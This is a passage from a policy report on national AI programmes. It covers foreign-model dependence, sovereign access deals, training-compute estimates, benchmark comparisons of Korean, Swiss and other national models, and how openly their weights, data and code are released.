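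Kazakhstan worked more closely with a foreign developer, building its national model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI. The Tony Blair Institute would call this "maker dependence", in which a government helps to develop the system, as opposed to "taker dependence", in which it accepts a finished product that it cannot modify or audit. A partner can teach skills that a country would not gain by downloading a model, but the country then depends on its relationship with one company. Kazakhstan also needs American hardware, and US export controls on Nvidia chips delayed its first supercomputer, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026).

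### Whether good open models will keep coming

The main weakness of building on foreign models is that future supply is uncertain. Meta has kept its newer model, Muse Spark, closed. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said it was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological capabilities had crossed the company's own threshold for high risk. Alibaba has signalled that it will become more closed too. These changes affect both the most popular base for national models and the one that was growing fastest in 2025.

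Moonshot still publishes its weights, but Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate before offering the model. A ministry that ran K3 on its own computers would probably be unaffected, but a national telephone company that hosted it for ministries and businesses might have to negotiate. Governments often want such companies to run their AI.

Withholding a model over safety, as Meta did, is more worrying for countries that adapt foreign models than withholding it for commercial reasons would be. A company that closes one model to make money may open the next, as Mistral did. If developers withhold models because they could be dangerous, they will have more reason to do so as models improve, and other countries will have only the models that developers consider safe to release.

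Supporters of adaptation can reply that nobody can take back a model that has already been downloaded. Meta's decision about Muse Spark doesn't affect Latam-GPT, which Chile can go on running, copying and retraining. This addresses the fear of losing a service, but not the fear of falling behind. As Cyron and Jitsev pointed out, nobody has shown that adapting an old generation of models can make it match a new one. How much this matters depends on the work. An old model may be adequate for translating letters or summarising medical records, but much less so for defending a bank against attackers who use the newest models.

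A country can also change suppliers. SEA-LION version 3 used Llama and Gemma 2, and version 4 used Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, according to *OpenSeal* (2026). Version 4.8 uses Nemotron. AI Singapore can reuse its texts, instruction examples and tests with each new base model, and these are probably worth more than any single version of SEA-LION. Changing the base model is easy as long as somebody still publishes a good one.

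Nvidia seems likely to keep releasing free models, because they create demand for its chips. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how it promotes Nemotron and its training software to governments as a kit for building their own models. AI Singapore used Nvidia's chips, base models and training software for version 4.8 of SEA-LION, with another Nemotron model as the teacher. It no longer depends on Meta, partly because it now relies more on Nvidia.

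National programmes are the other source of new base models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* finds that 43 of 50 government-backed language model projects have released their weights in some form or promised to. A good Korean model could therefore become the base for a Vietnamese one. This helps countries that adapt existing models, but the Tony Blair Institute's advice works best if some governments do not follow it and train their own base models instead.

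### Buying access

Developers don't publish the weights of the strongest models, so a government that wants to use these models has to buy access. American companies increasingly sell this access, along with chips and cloud services, under the label of sovereignty. Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI offered as of mid-2026.

Nvidia sells predesigned AI data centres, which it calls AI factories, and often works with the national telephone company. The survey found them in 25 countries, including Armenia, Ecuador and Vietnam. Some take as little as 90 days to set up.

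The cloud companies offer several levels of separation from the United States. In the simplest arrangement, the American company runs the cloud but processes the data locally, and may let the customer keep the encryption keys. For more protection, a local company can run the cloud with American technology. In France, for example, Bleu uses Microsoft's and S3NS uses Google's. Defence and intelligence agencies can buy systems that have no connection to the vendor's network and sometimes none to the internet.

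OpenAI sells access to its models but not their weights. Its OpenAI for Countries programme had 18 initiatives by June 2026. About half involved Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, and six were only for education. OpenAI can adapt ChatGPT to a country's language and public services, but the country cannot inspect or change the underlying model. A government that is short of money may be able to provide data instead, as Iceland did in a partnership to preserve its language.

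Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies. Four of the five companies fund Stanford HAI, which published the survey, so hostility toward them is unlikely to explain the criticism.

The offers also fall short of the Tony Blair Institute's ideal contract. Microsoft and AWS have promised to go to court against any order to suspend their services in Europe, but they could lose. OpenAI shelved its Stargate project in Britain without a government order. A buyer can ask for compensation in such cases, but a company cannot remove by contract its own government's power to interrupt access. Small countries will find it especially hard to get strong guarantees, so the institute's idea of negotiating as a group deserves more attention.

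The American government now helps sell American AI abroad. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program to promote packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications. In November 2026, the Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages, each put together by several companies. From 30 November, companies could also apply with proposals for particular foreign customers, according to the Chinese newswire Cailian Press.

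The U.S. Department of Commerce has started to write "SI", for superintelligence, where it used to write "AI". The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new centre that will be the main gateway for SI exports. In November, the department announced an agreement to allow exports to Qatar of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). For a buyer like Qatar, permission to buy the chips is a large part of what the United States has to offer.

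Chile shows that a country can both adapt foreign models and buy access to them. On 17 November its science ministry signed a memorandum with OpenAI to bring AI into public administration, train civil servants and help start-ups develop applications. The exports programme supports the partnership, and OpenAI is one of its "anchor" partners. Chile therefore has Latam-GPT, which nobody can withdraw, and access to much stronger models, which it could lose. This seems a sensible combination for a country of its size, provided that its ministries test Latam-GPT on their work.

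### A country that does everything

The United Arab Emirates buys foreign technology, hosts it and trains its own models. Its purchases include Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which the American company Oracle operates with just over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to CNAS. The $3.54 billion budget comes to more than $800,000 per chip, so it must pay for much more than chips.

The Emirates also host Stargate UAE, a very large data centre project with OpenAI and Nvidia. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the country accepted export controls and limits on working with China in return for access to American computing power.

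The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, trains the Falcon models from scratch. Two other Emirati organisations, G42 and the AI university MBZUAI, instead built their reasoning model, K2-Think, on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They released it in September 2025, months after the announcement of Stargate UAE. A promise to limit cooperation with China evidently did not stop them from using a Chinese model, and they didn't need Alibaba's help because the weights were public.

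The Tony Blair Institute praises the Emirates for turning dependence into a "managed asset". It also cites Falcon, Jais and K2-Think as Arabic models that show how a country can shape the way AI represents its language and culture. That overstates the case for K2-Think, which started from a Chinese model, and for Falcon, whose developers trained it mainly on English. The better reason for such work is that it gives the country engineers who can judge foreign companies' products, and a fallback if a deal fails.

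Few governments can afford all of this. Kenya, another of the institute's examples, is concentrating on negotiated access, data protection and local skills, and hopes to develop more of its own technology later. Its biggest project is a planned $1 billion data centre campus that would run on geothermal power. The investors are Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, so the Emirates are one of Kenya's foreign suppliers.

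## How the models compare in scale and performance

Motif 3, the highest-scoring model from any national programme in August 2026, scored about three quarters as high as the best American model on the same tests. Whether that is close enough depends on the task. The gap in computing power is far larger than the gap in scores, which is the main reason to think a small programme can produce a useful model.

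### Estimating training compute

Developers often keep a model's training compute to themselves, but anyone can estimate it if they publish two other numbers. For each token, the model multiplies a value by each active parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That is where the rule of thumb comes from:

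training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For SK Telecom's A.X K1, that is 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The training stages in the company's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) add up to 9.26 trillion tokens, so the 10 trillion is rounded and the estimate could be nearer 1.8 × 10²⁴. The report's hardware figures allow a second check. SK Telecom measured about 302 trillion operations per second on each H200 chip. If 1,536 of them had run at that speed for all 73 days, they would have done 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

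The second figure is probably too high, because SK Telecom started with only 1,024 chips, measured the speed on a smaller cluster, and must have lost some time to interruptions. The two figures would match if the chips had averaged about two thirds of the measured speed, which is plausible. SK Telecom had planned for 2.5 × 10²⁴. An estimate of 2 × 10²⁴ is therefore accurate enough for comparing models, though not for distinguishing two that differ by a fifth.

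The chips were much slower at first, at 95 trillion operations per second. The team tripled that speed, mostly by changing how it split the model among the chips. That was still slower than planned, so the team added 512 chips. South Korea's ministry wants teams to train from scratch partly so that they learn to solve such problems.

SK Telecom has not disclosed what A.X K1 cost. Pre-training took up to 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost between $3.5 million and $19 million at the rates implied by India's subsidy and South Korea's rentals.

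American developers publish much less about their best models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. That is about 250 times the compute used to train A.X K1, and training the leading models of late 2026 probably took more.

### The models side by side

The table below gives the developers' own figures where possible and compute estimates based on the rule of thumb. A dash marks an undisclosed or unconfirmed figure. DeepSeek-V3 and Nemotron 3 Super are there for comparison.

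| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (10²⁴ operations) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | Dec 2024 | 671B | 37B | 14.8T | 3.3 | $5.6M, final run only |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japan) | Dec 2024 | 172B | 172B | 2.1T | 2.2 | – |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Sep 2025 | 70B | 70B | 15T | 6.3 | – |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | Dec 2025 | 519B | 33B | 10T | 2.0 | Undisclosed |
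| Nemotron 3 Super (US) | Mar 2026 | 120B | 12B | 25T | 1.8 | – |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | Mar 2026 | 105B | 10.3B | 12T | 0.7 | – |
| Soofi S (Germany) | Jun 2026 | 30B | 3B | 27T | 0.5 | – |
| A.X K2 (South Korea) | Jul 2026 | 688B | 33B | 8.2T | 1.6 | – |
| Motif 3 (South Korea) | Jul 2026 | 314B | 13.2B | 12.5T | 1.0 | About $15M with experiments (outside estimate) |
| K2 Horizon (UAE) | Sep 2026 | 375B | 23B | – | – | – |
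| Eka-1 (India) | 2026 | 26.3B | – | 7.5T | Up to 1.2 | $2M–3M, final run only |

The figure for Sarvam's active parameters comes from *Sarvam 105b*, a page by Vultr, a cloud company that hosts the model. The estimate for Eka-1 assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, so the true figure is lower if Eka-1 is a mixture of experts.

Apertus used the most computing of the national models with a known total. It used about three times as much as A.X K1, despite having less than a seventh of the parameters, because it uses all 70 billion of them for every token and its developers trained it on more text. The newer Korean models used much less computing than Apertus. Most of these programmes, like the American Nemotron, worked at roughly the scale of DeepSeek-V3 or below. The gap of several hundred times exists only between these programmes and the proprietary frontier models.

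Comparing total parameters exaggerates the gap between national models and the largest models. CNAS contrasts the small size of most national models with the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3, but Kimi K3 uses an estimated 50 billion parameters per token, only about one and a half times as many as A.X K1. South Korea's science minister made a similar comparison in August between his country's models, which have 300 to 750 billion parameters, and foreign models with several trillion. A country that tries to close the gap in total parameters might pay for a very large model that isn't very good.

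SK Telecom's next model, A.X K2, trained on 18 percent fewer tokens than A.X K1 but scored higher in all of the company's tests, by more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company collected about 16 trillion tokens of candidate text, far more than it could train on, and used a small classifier to score documents for educational value. From the second stage of training, the company also scored documents for difficulty and saved the most demanding text for later. Pre-training took about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, a third of the chip-hours used for A.X K1.

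This progress relied partly on other developers' work. SK Telecom took most of its English web text from a collection that Nvidia publishes, adapted a method from DeepSeek for handling long documents, and used stronger open models to generate some of its training data.

### What the Artificial Analysis index measures

Developers' own benchmark results are hard to compare because each developer chooses the tests and the models it compares against. For example, SK Telecom calls A.X K2 competitive with strong open-weight models, and in the company's own tests the model matches or beats them in mathematics and Korean. But it is far behind the best of them on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

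Artificial Analysis puts every model through the same tests, of which there were nine in the version of the index behind the August 2026 scores:

- **Work and software.** GDPval-AA sets tasks from real jobs, τ³-Banking tests whether a model can use a bank's tools to help customers, and Terminal-Bench has it complete jobs by typing commands into a computer. SciCode tests scientific programming.
- **Science and hard questions.** GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt contain questions at or beyond graduate level, the last of them in physics.
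- **Facts and long documents.** AA-Omniscience rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, while AA-LCR tests reasoning across long documents.

The index doesn't test Korean or any other national language, which matters a good deal for models that governments fund partly to serve local speakers. Edaily, a Korean business newspaper, points out that a single score is also a poor measure of a model's cost, speed or reliability in a particular industry.

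The Korean scores published on 26 August come from Kim's *AAII* (2026). The other scores come from Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026), and a copy of the ranking in LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*. Kimi K3's score dates from its launch in July.

| Model | Country | Weights | Score |
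|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | Closed | 63 |
| Kimi K3 | China | Open | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Open | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Open | 53 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | China | Open | 52 |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | Open | 47 |
| Solar Pro 4 | South Korea | Closed | 42 |
| Inkling | United States | Open | 42 |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | Open | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | South Korea | Open | 31 |

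Artificial Analysis ranked South Korea a clear third among countries and found that Motif's and Upstage's models were the best from outside the United States and China. This implies that no model it had tested from Europe, Canada, India, Japan or the Emirates scored above 42. Third place is an achievement for South Korea, but it reflects a lead over countries that are even further behind the United States and China.

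Qwen 3.8 27B poses the most difficult comparison for national programmes. It outscored every Korean model with 27 billion parameters, about as many as Soket's Eka-1. A small model can evidently do well, so a small country has less excuse for poor results if it can afford only small models. A new national model also has to meet a higher standard, because a ministry could run Qwen on very modest hardware instead.

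Models that trail the frontier can still be useful. On GDPval-AA, Upstage's Solar Pro 4 has an Elo rating of 1,277, against a human baseline of 1,000. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and a 277-point lead means that Solar Pro 4 should win about five in six against the baseline. Its predecessor, Solar Pro 3, was rated 498. According to CNAS, the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents and got better results than with Meta's Llama Scout.

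Foreign models are often both better and cheaper. Upstage charges $1.20 per million output tokens for Solar Pro 4, while DeepSeek charges $0.28 for V4 Flash, which scores 52. A Korean company would need a reason other than quality or price to choose Upstage, such as distrust of Chinese suppliers.

Some of the improvement in scores also comes from changes in behaviour that add no knowledge. Solar Pro 3 attempted 92 percent of the factual questions in AA-Omniscience and Solar Pro 4 attempted only 41 percent, but both answered 19 percent of all the questions correctly. Because the test roughly subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the score rose from −53 to −1. The gain is real, since a model that declines to answer is more useful than one that invents answers. By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Sarvam's models in April attempted far more questions than they could answer correctly.

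### Motif 3 and the price of a good model

Motif 3 is the best evidence that a national model can be cheap and fairly good. Kan and colleagues estimate that its team of fewer than 30 people used about $15 million of computing, including experiments, on 768 B200 chips. Motif 3 scored higher than Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Kan and colleagues call the best American open models. Inkling's developer, Thinking Machines, raised $2 billion in its first funding round, over 100 times as much as Motif had raised in total. The only open models that scored higher than Motif 3 were several Chinese ones.

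Motif's technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), explains some of the efficiency. Each expert layer uses eight of its 384 experts for any token, plus one that is always on, so the model activates only about 4 percent of its parameters at a time. The team also designed a new attention mechanism, the part of the model that determines how much each earlier token affects the prediction of the next one. In trials with models of about 10 billion parameters, the new design reached the same prediction error as a widely used alternative with 9.2 percent fewer training tokens.

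After pre-training, Motif made seven specialist versions of the model. It trained six by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and the seventh on examples of software engineering. It then trained the final model to imitate all seven.

Motif's $15 million figure is believable. If its chips ran as fast as SK Telecom's B200s did for A.X K2, pre-training would have taken about a month. At South Korea's rental rate of about $7 per chip-hour, it would have cost less than $4 million, leaving over $11 million for experiments and later training. Soket's final run made up a similar share of its research costs.

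However, the figure covers only computing and leaves out salaries, data and the experience Motif had gained from earlier models. Motif Technologies (2025) trained the first of these, with 2.6 billion parameters, on 384 AMD chips for 42 days. By December 2025, a Motif model with 12.7 billion parameters had the highest index score of any Korean model, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark*. Motif also built on other developers' published work, including an attention gate from Alibaba's Qwen models and a training method and software from DeepSeek. Developing those designs from scratch would have meant paying for all the failed experiments behind them.

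A team that turned out to be very good spent $15 million to follow closely behind the leading models. A government can't assume that the same money will buy the same result. SK Telecom used about 60 percent more computing to pre-train A.X K2, which scored 12 points lower.

### Whether Motif trained for the tests

Kan and colleagues acknowledge the possible objection that Motif 3's developers "benchmaxxed" it, or tuned it to score well on benchmarks at the expense of everything else. The suspicion is reasonable because Motif 3 came last with the Korean tournament's experts and users. Artificial Analysis found no systematic memorisation, but a team can tune a model to a benchmark without copying any of the questions, by training it on similar tasks until it does better on them than on ordinary work.

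Motif's training method fits this description to some extent. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that software can grade, and many benchmarks consist of such tasks. Motif also trained the model to decline questions it couldn't answer, which AA-Omniscience rewards. But every leading developer uses both practices, and both can make a model more useful.

Kim (2026) reported that Motif 3 led the four Korean competitors in six of the index's nine parts, so its lead did not come from a single over-practised test. Opper's *Motif 3*, a page that collects results from Artificial Analysis, lists the model's scores as 83 percent on GPQA Diamond's science questions but only 5 percent on a test of reasoning about professional documents. Its score of 31 percent on GDPval converts to an Elo rating of about 1,120 on Artificial Analysis's usual scale. That would put it above the human baseline but well below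 Solar Pro 4, although the two models' ratings may come from different versions of the test.

Motif 3 therefore looks like a strong model that is better at exams than at office work. That would explain its high score and poor user ratings without assuming any cheating. Blind trials would test this explanation, but the Korean tournament didn't use them.

### How many months behind

A gap in test scores is hard to interpret, so researchers often ask how much earlier a leading developer had an equally good model. They need scores for both models from the same version of the tests, which greatly limits the comparisons they can make.

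Solar Pro 4 scored 42 when Upstage released it in August. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 43, and Artificial Analysis (2026) was already discussing it on 30 April, so Upstage was more than three months behind China's open models. GLM-5.2, which scored 53, came out on 16 June according to Epoch AI, so Motif was at least a few weeks behind when it published Motif 3 in July. Both gaps could be larger, because another Chinese model may have reached the same scores earlier.

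Dan Wang estimates that China's best models are themselves six to nine months behind America's. Adding the two gaps puts Motif 3 at least seven months or so behind the frontier, though this is rough because Wang wasn't measuring the gap on this index. A seven-month lag would mean that several newer models had taken the lead in the meantime. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has stayed ahead for much longer than three months.

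A.X K1's lag varied by skill, so a single figure in months doesn't describe it well. In SK Telecom's tests, it scored 89.8 in competition mathematics, ahead of the 88.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1, a model about four months older. On long documents it scored only 36, against DeepSeek's 53. The long-document result matters more to a ministry that wants to analyse long files.

### Whether the gap is closing

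South Korea's best models have improved quickly. Solar Pro 3, released in April 2026, scored 14 on the index, and its successor scored 42 on the same version. In April, the ten best open models were all Chinese, and the best two from elsewhere came from Google and Nvidia. By August, South Korea's Motif had overtaken the American open models.

None of this shows that South Korea is catching up with the frontier, because the frontier also advanced. Older and newer scores aren't directly comparable, since Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests that have become too easy. The leading Korean model scored 45 in December 2025 and 47 in August 2026, but the later tests were harder, so the two-point gain understates the progress. According to Opper, Motif 3 itself scores 33.6 on another version of the index, although the model has not become worse.

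The same problem affects K2 Horizon, which the Emirati AI university MBZUAI (2026) launched in September as the largest fully open model yet. It scores 31 in Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, well above the median of 18 for open models of similar size. Its score is as low as K-EXAONE 2.0's in August, but if it comes from the same tests as Motif 3's 33.6, K2 Horizon is nearly as good as South Korea's best model.

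Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which estimates each model's general ability from its results and the difficulty of the tests used. This puts models evaluated on different tests on one scale. If the best national models improve faster on that scale than the best American ones over two or three rounds of releases, the gap is closing. One good release isn't enough evidence, because national programmes publish major models only once or twice a year, and their models compare most favourably just after a release.

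The three remaining Korean teams will finish their next models at the end of January 2027, allowing another round of comparison. The results would be more convincing if the tests were new, because no team could have prepared its model for them.

South Korea's Frontier AI programme will show how much a model's performance depends on computing power. At the speed SK Telecom got from its B200s, 10,000 chips could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, over 20 times A.X K1's training compute but only about a tenth of Grok 4's. The Vera Rubin chips that the ministry plans to buy are faster. If a model trained on that scale scores little better than Motif 3's successors, a shortage of computing power was probably not the main thing holding the Korean teams back.

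## How open the models are

Most government-backed projects release their models' weights or promise to, but far fewer publish their training text. Outsiders can therefore use most national models but cannot examine the text used to train them.

### What a developer can publish

An outsider can check a release for six things:

- **Weights.** Anyone with enough chips can run the model on their own computers, fine-tune it and keep using it after the developer has lost interest. The weights reveal very little about the training text.
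- **Training data.** An auditor can search it for private information, copyrighted books or the answers to a benchmark. A speaker of a small language can see how much of that language it contains.
- **Training code.** Another team can repeat or continue the training without first writing its own software for running thousands of chips together.
- **A report of the method.** Other teams can learn from the design and from the mistakes. For example, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, admit that they had to restart one training run. Their scripts had left out the best English web text, mathematics and code, because the files were scattered across personal folders.
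- **Intermediate versions.** Researchers can use these snapshots to study when a model picks up a skill or memorises a text. A team can also go back to one and continue with different data.
- **Licence.** This sets out what users may legally do. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, permanently allows anyone to use, change and sell the work. Other licences forbid commercial use or particular applications.

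An open-weight model needs only the first of these, and a fully open one needs nearly all of them. Few models are fully open. Stanford HAI looked at 95 notable AI models from 2025, which Epoch AI selected for technical advances, historical importance or citations. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of them and released it as open source for only 4. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. Developers offered 45 of the 2025 models through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without having its weights.

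Companies have also become less forthcoming as measured by the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. According to Stanford HAI, the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with training data among the largest gaps in disclosure. Some of the drop is because the 2025 edition used revised, harder criteria and covered new companies.

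### Why Switzerland published everything

Apertus is one of the few national models with all six parts. ETH Zurich, the Lausanne university EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the first version in September 2025. At the launch, EPFL's Martin Jaggi called it a "blueprint" for a trustworthy, sovereign and inclusive model (EPFL's *Apertus*).

Xu and colleagues argue that language models are becoming infrastructure, and that public institutions should build them in the open so that nobody has to depend on a few providers. They want users to be able to study how a model was trained, run it themselves and control where their data goes. They also want universities to have the expertise to teach future engineers.

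Independence from providers mostly requires open weights. The canton of Ticino, which translates confidential documents with Apertus, could have kept them just as private with a downloaded Llama or Qwen. The other parts matter to people who need to know how a developer made the model. AI Singapore built one version of SEA-LION on Apertus for this reason. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Leslie Teo of AI Singapore called Apertus "one of the few truly open-source models in the world" and said that researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data a developer used. Bajour, an online newspaper in Basel, uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts and gives a similar reason (CSCS, 2026).

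The main benefit of full openness is probably that many people can each check or reuse the part they care about. A rights holder can search the training set for one book, and another developer can copy one filter. Very few people will ever inspect the whole training set or repeat the training.

### How the Swiss team trained Apertus

The first Apertus models had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe training both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of the data non-English. For the larger model they used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips in Alps, the supercomputer at CSCS. They estimate its training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the 6.3 × 10²⁴ that the rule of thumb gives.

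Although anyone may reproduce Apertus, few can afford to. The main training run took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost very roughly $8 million to $42 million at the rates implied by India's subsidy and South Korea's rentals. The team thinks a repeat would take 90 days on 4,096 chips.

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these requests usually apply only the ones in force when the crawler visited. If an owner first blocked AI crawlers in 2024, such a developer could still train on a copy of the site from 2015.

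Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied websites' January 2025 restrictions on AI crawlers to web data going back to 2013. They took the million websites that contributed the most English text and the million that contributed the most text in other languages, then downloaded the robots.txt files they could still reach. If a site's file blocked AI crawlers, they removed the blocked pages from every year of the data. They lost about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the tokens in other languages.

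The method has gaps. If the team couldn't find a site's robots.txt file, it treated the owner as having given permission. This mattered more when Xu and colleagues added images for version 1.5. Their exclusion list removed about 2 percent of one large collection. Keeping only the sites in their robots.txt database would have removed about 96 percent, because they had no record of whether most of the sites' owners gave permission. They couldn't filter some other image collections at all, because the data did not include the address of the original page.

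Version 1.5 also started from the weights of version 1.0. If a site owner refused in 2026, the team could leave the site out of the new training data, but version 1.5 may have kept what version 1.0 had learned from that site.

**Memorised text.** A model can learn a passage so well that it recites it, which creates copyright and privacy problems. Ordinary training measures how badly the model predicts every token. The Swiss team used a "goldfish loss", which ignores about one token in 50:

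loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token, xᵢ. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts in training and 0 if the software ignores it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The software chooses which tokens to ignore by a fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before each one, so it ignores the same tokens whenever a passage is repeated. Because the model isn't trained to predict those tokens, its output usually departs from the original text there when someone asks it to recite the passage.

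To test this, the team planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. They then gave the model the start of each passage and compared its continuation with the original. The overlap was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, no higher than for passages the model had never seen.

The exceptions were 22 passages out of 10,672, all from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many versions of these with different line breaks, and even a small difference changes which tokens the software ignores, so one copy can supply the words missing from another. A modern article that hundreds of sites have reprinted could have the same problem. The test measures only close copying, so a model that passes it may still paraphrase a book at length.

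### What openness cost in performance

Teo says that a truly open model has to do without some data and performs worse as a result. Excluding only the sites that refuse crawlers seems to have little effect on performance so far. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compares models trained with and without the data that sites block through robots.txt and finds no significant gap. But the experiments covered only models that a university could afford to train, and the effect could grow as more sites refuse.

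The first Apertus was weak. After fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 69.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 30.8 on competition mathematics. Meta's Llama 3.3, an open-weight model of the same size, scored 87.5 and 60.3. But OLMo 2, a fully open American model with 32 billion parameters, scored 77.9 and 44.3, so openness alone cannot explain Apertus's low scores.

The team had not yet used reinforcement learning, which improves mathematics in particular. It also suspected that its adjustments to the larger model's weights during training were too small, and Xu and colleagues later got better results by doubling their size. Training on 1,811 languages may also have reduced performance in English somewhat.

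Version 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026. The team trained the smaller model on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion, including images and sound. It then added reinforcement learning and an optional mode in which the model reasons before answering. It gave the larger model only half the extra training it had planned, to free chips for the next Apertus. These are average scores for the smaller base model, before fine-tuning, and for models of similar size:

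| Base model | Release | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | Reasoning, mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | Fully open | 66.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Fully open | 66.6 | 43.5 | 53.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Fully open | 61.9 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 68.6 | 42.1 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Open-weight | 69.6 | 60.1 | 71.9 |

Apertus has nearly caught up with OLMo in reasoning, mathematics and code, and has passed Meta's older model. Apertus and OLMo trail Qwen by about 17 points or more in the last two columns. Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this lead comes from text that an open developer could not use, and how much comes from better methods, more computing power or training on material similar to the tests.

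Swiss users report a similar gap. An engineer at Artificialy, a company in Ticino that uses Apertus extensively, told Ibrahim that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, found version 1.5 clearly better but still less faithful to its sources than commercial models, and has not used Apertus in client projects. Apertus has had over 4 million downloads, but its community lead knows of only about 70 outside deployments.

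Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models. That is reasonable for a research project, but a ministry choosing a model will still compare Apertus with them, and may well pick the better one if it doesn't need to see the training data.

### How the programmes compare

The table shows what developers have published for particular models. A dash means that a release or its terms are unconfirmed.

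| Model | Weights | Training data | Training code | Technical report | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apache 2.0, plus a use policy |
| EuroLLM-22B (Europe) | Yes | Multilingual web data | Yes | Yes | – |
| LLM-jp-3 172B (Japan) | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| EUROPA (Europe, due 2027) | Required | Promised | Promised | – | Free for companies and governments |
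| A.X K2 (South Korea) | Yes | – | – | Yes | Commercial use |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (South Korea) | Yes | – | – | – | Commercial use |
| Solar Pro 4 (South Korea) | No | – | – | – | Paid access |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | Yes | – | – | – | Permissive |
| Eka-1 (India) | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | Yes | – | – | – | Apache 2.0 |
| Cohere Command A (Canada, 2025) | Yes | – | – | Yes | Non-commercial |
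| Falcon-H1 (UAE, 2025) | Yes | – | – | Yes | Own licence with banned uses |
| Kimi K3 (China) | Yes | – | – | – | Large hosting firms must negotiate |
| Claude Opus 5 (United States) | No | – | – | – | Paid access |

The entries for A.X K2 and K-EXAONE 2.0 rely on the licences the Korean teams proposed when they joined the tournament. The Indian government first presented Eka-1 on 3 November. Soket published the weights about a month later, when it announced its funding, 김 reports.

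Universities and public research centres developed the models that come with their training data, while most companies release only the weights. A company that publishes its data helps its rivals and makes it easier for copyright holders to check whether their work was used. Governments can also make data harder to publish. South Korea set aside money for broadcast video, for example, and broadcasters may not want their archives released along with a model. Developers may therefore be least able to publish the data that makes their models more local.

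Models described as "open" also have different licence terms. A researcher can study Command A, but a business needs Cohere's agreement to use it commercially. To download Apertus, users must accept a use policy and share their email address and username, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. The team can then send them updates, but someone who gets a copy from another user may never see the policy.

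Even Apertus is not fully open. Its developers published a charter of 11 principles for the model's behaviour, which survey respondents overwhelmingly supported. To train the first version to follow the charter, they used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to score Apertus's answers from 1 to 9. Anyone can download the same Qwen model and repeat the scoring, but nobody outside Alibaba can trace the scores back to that model's training data.

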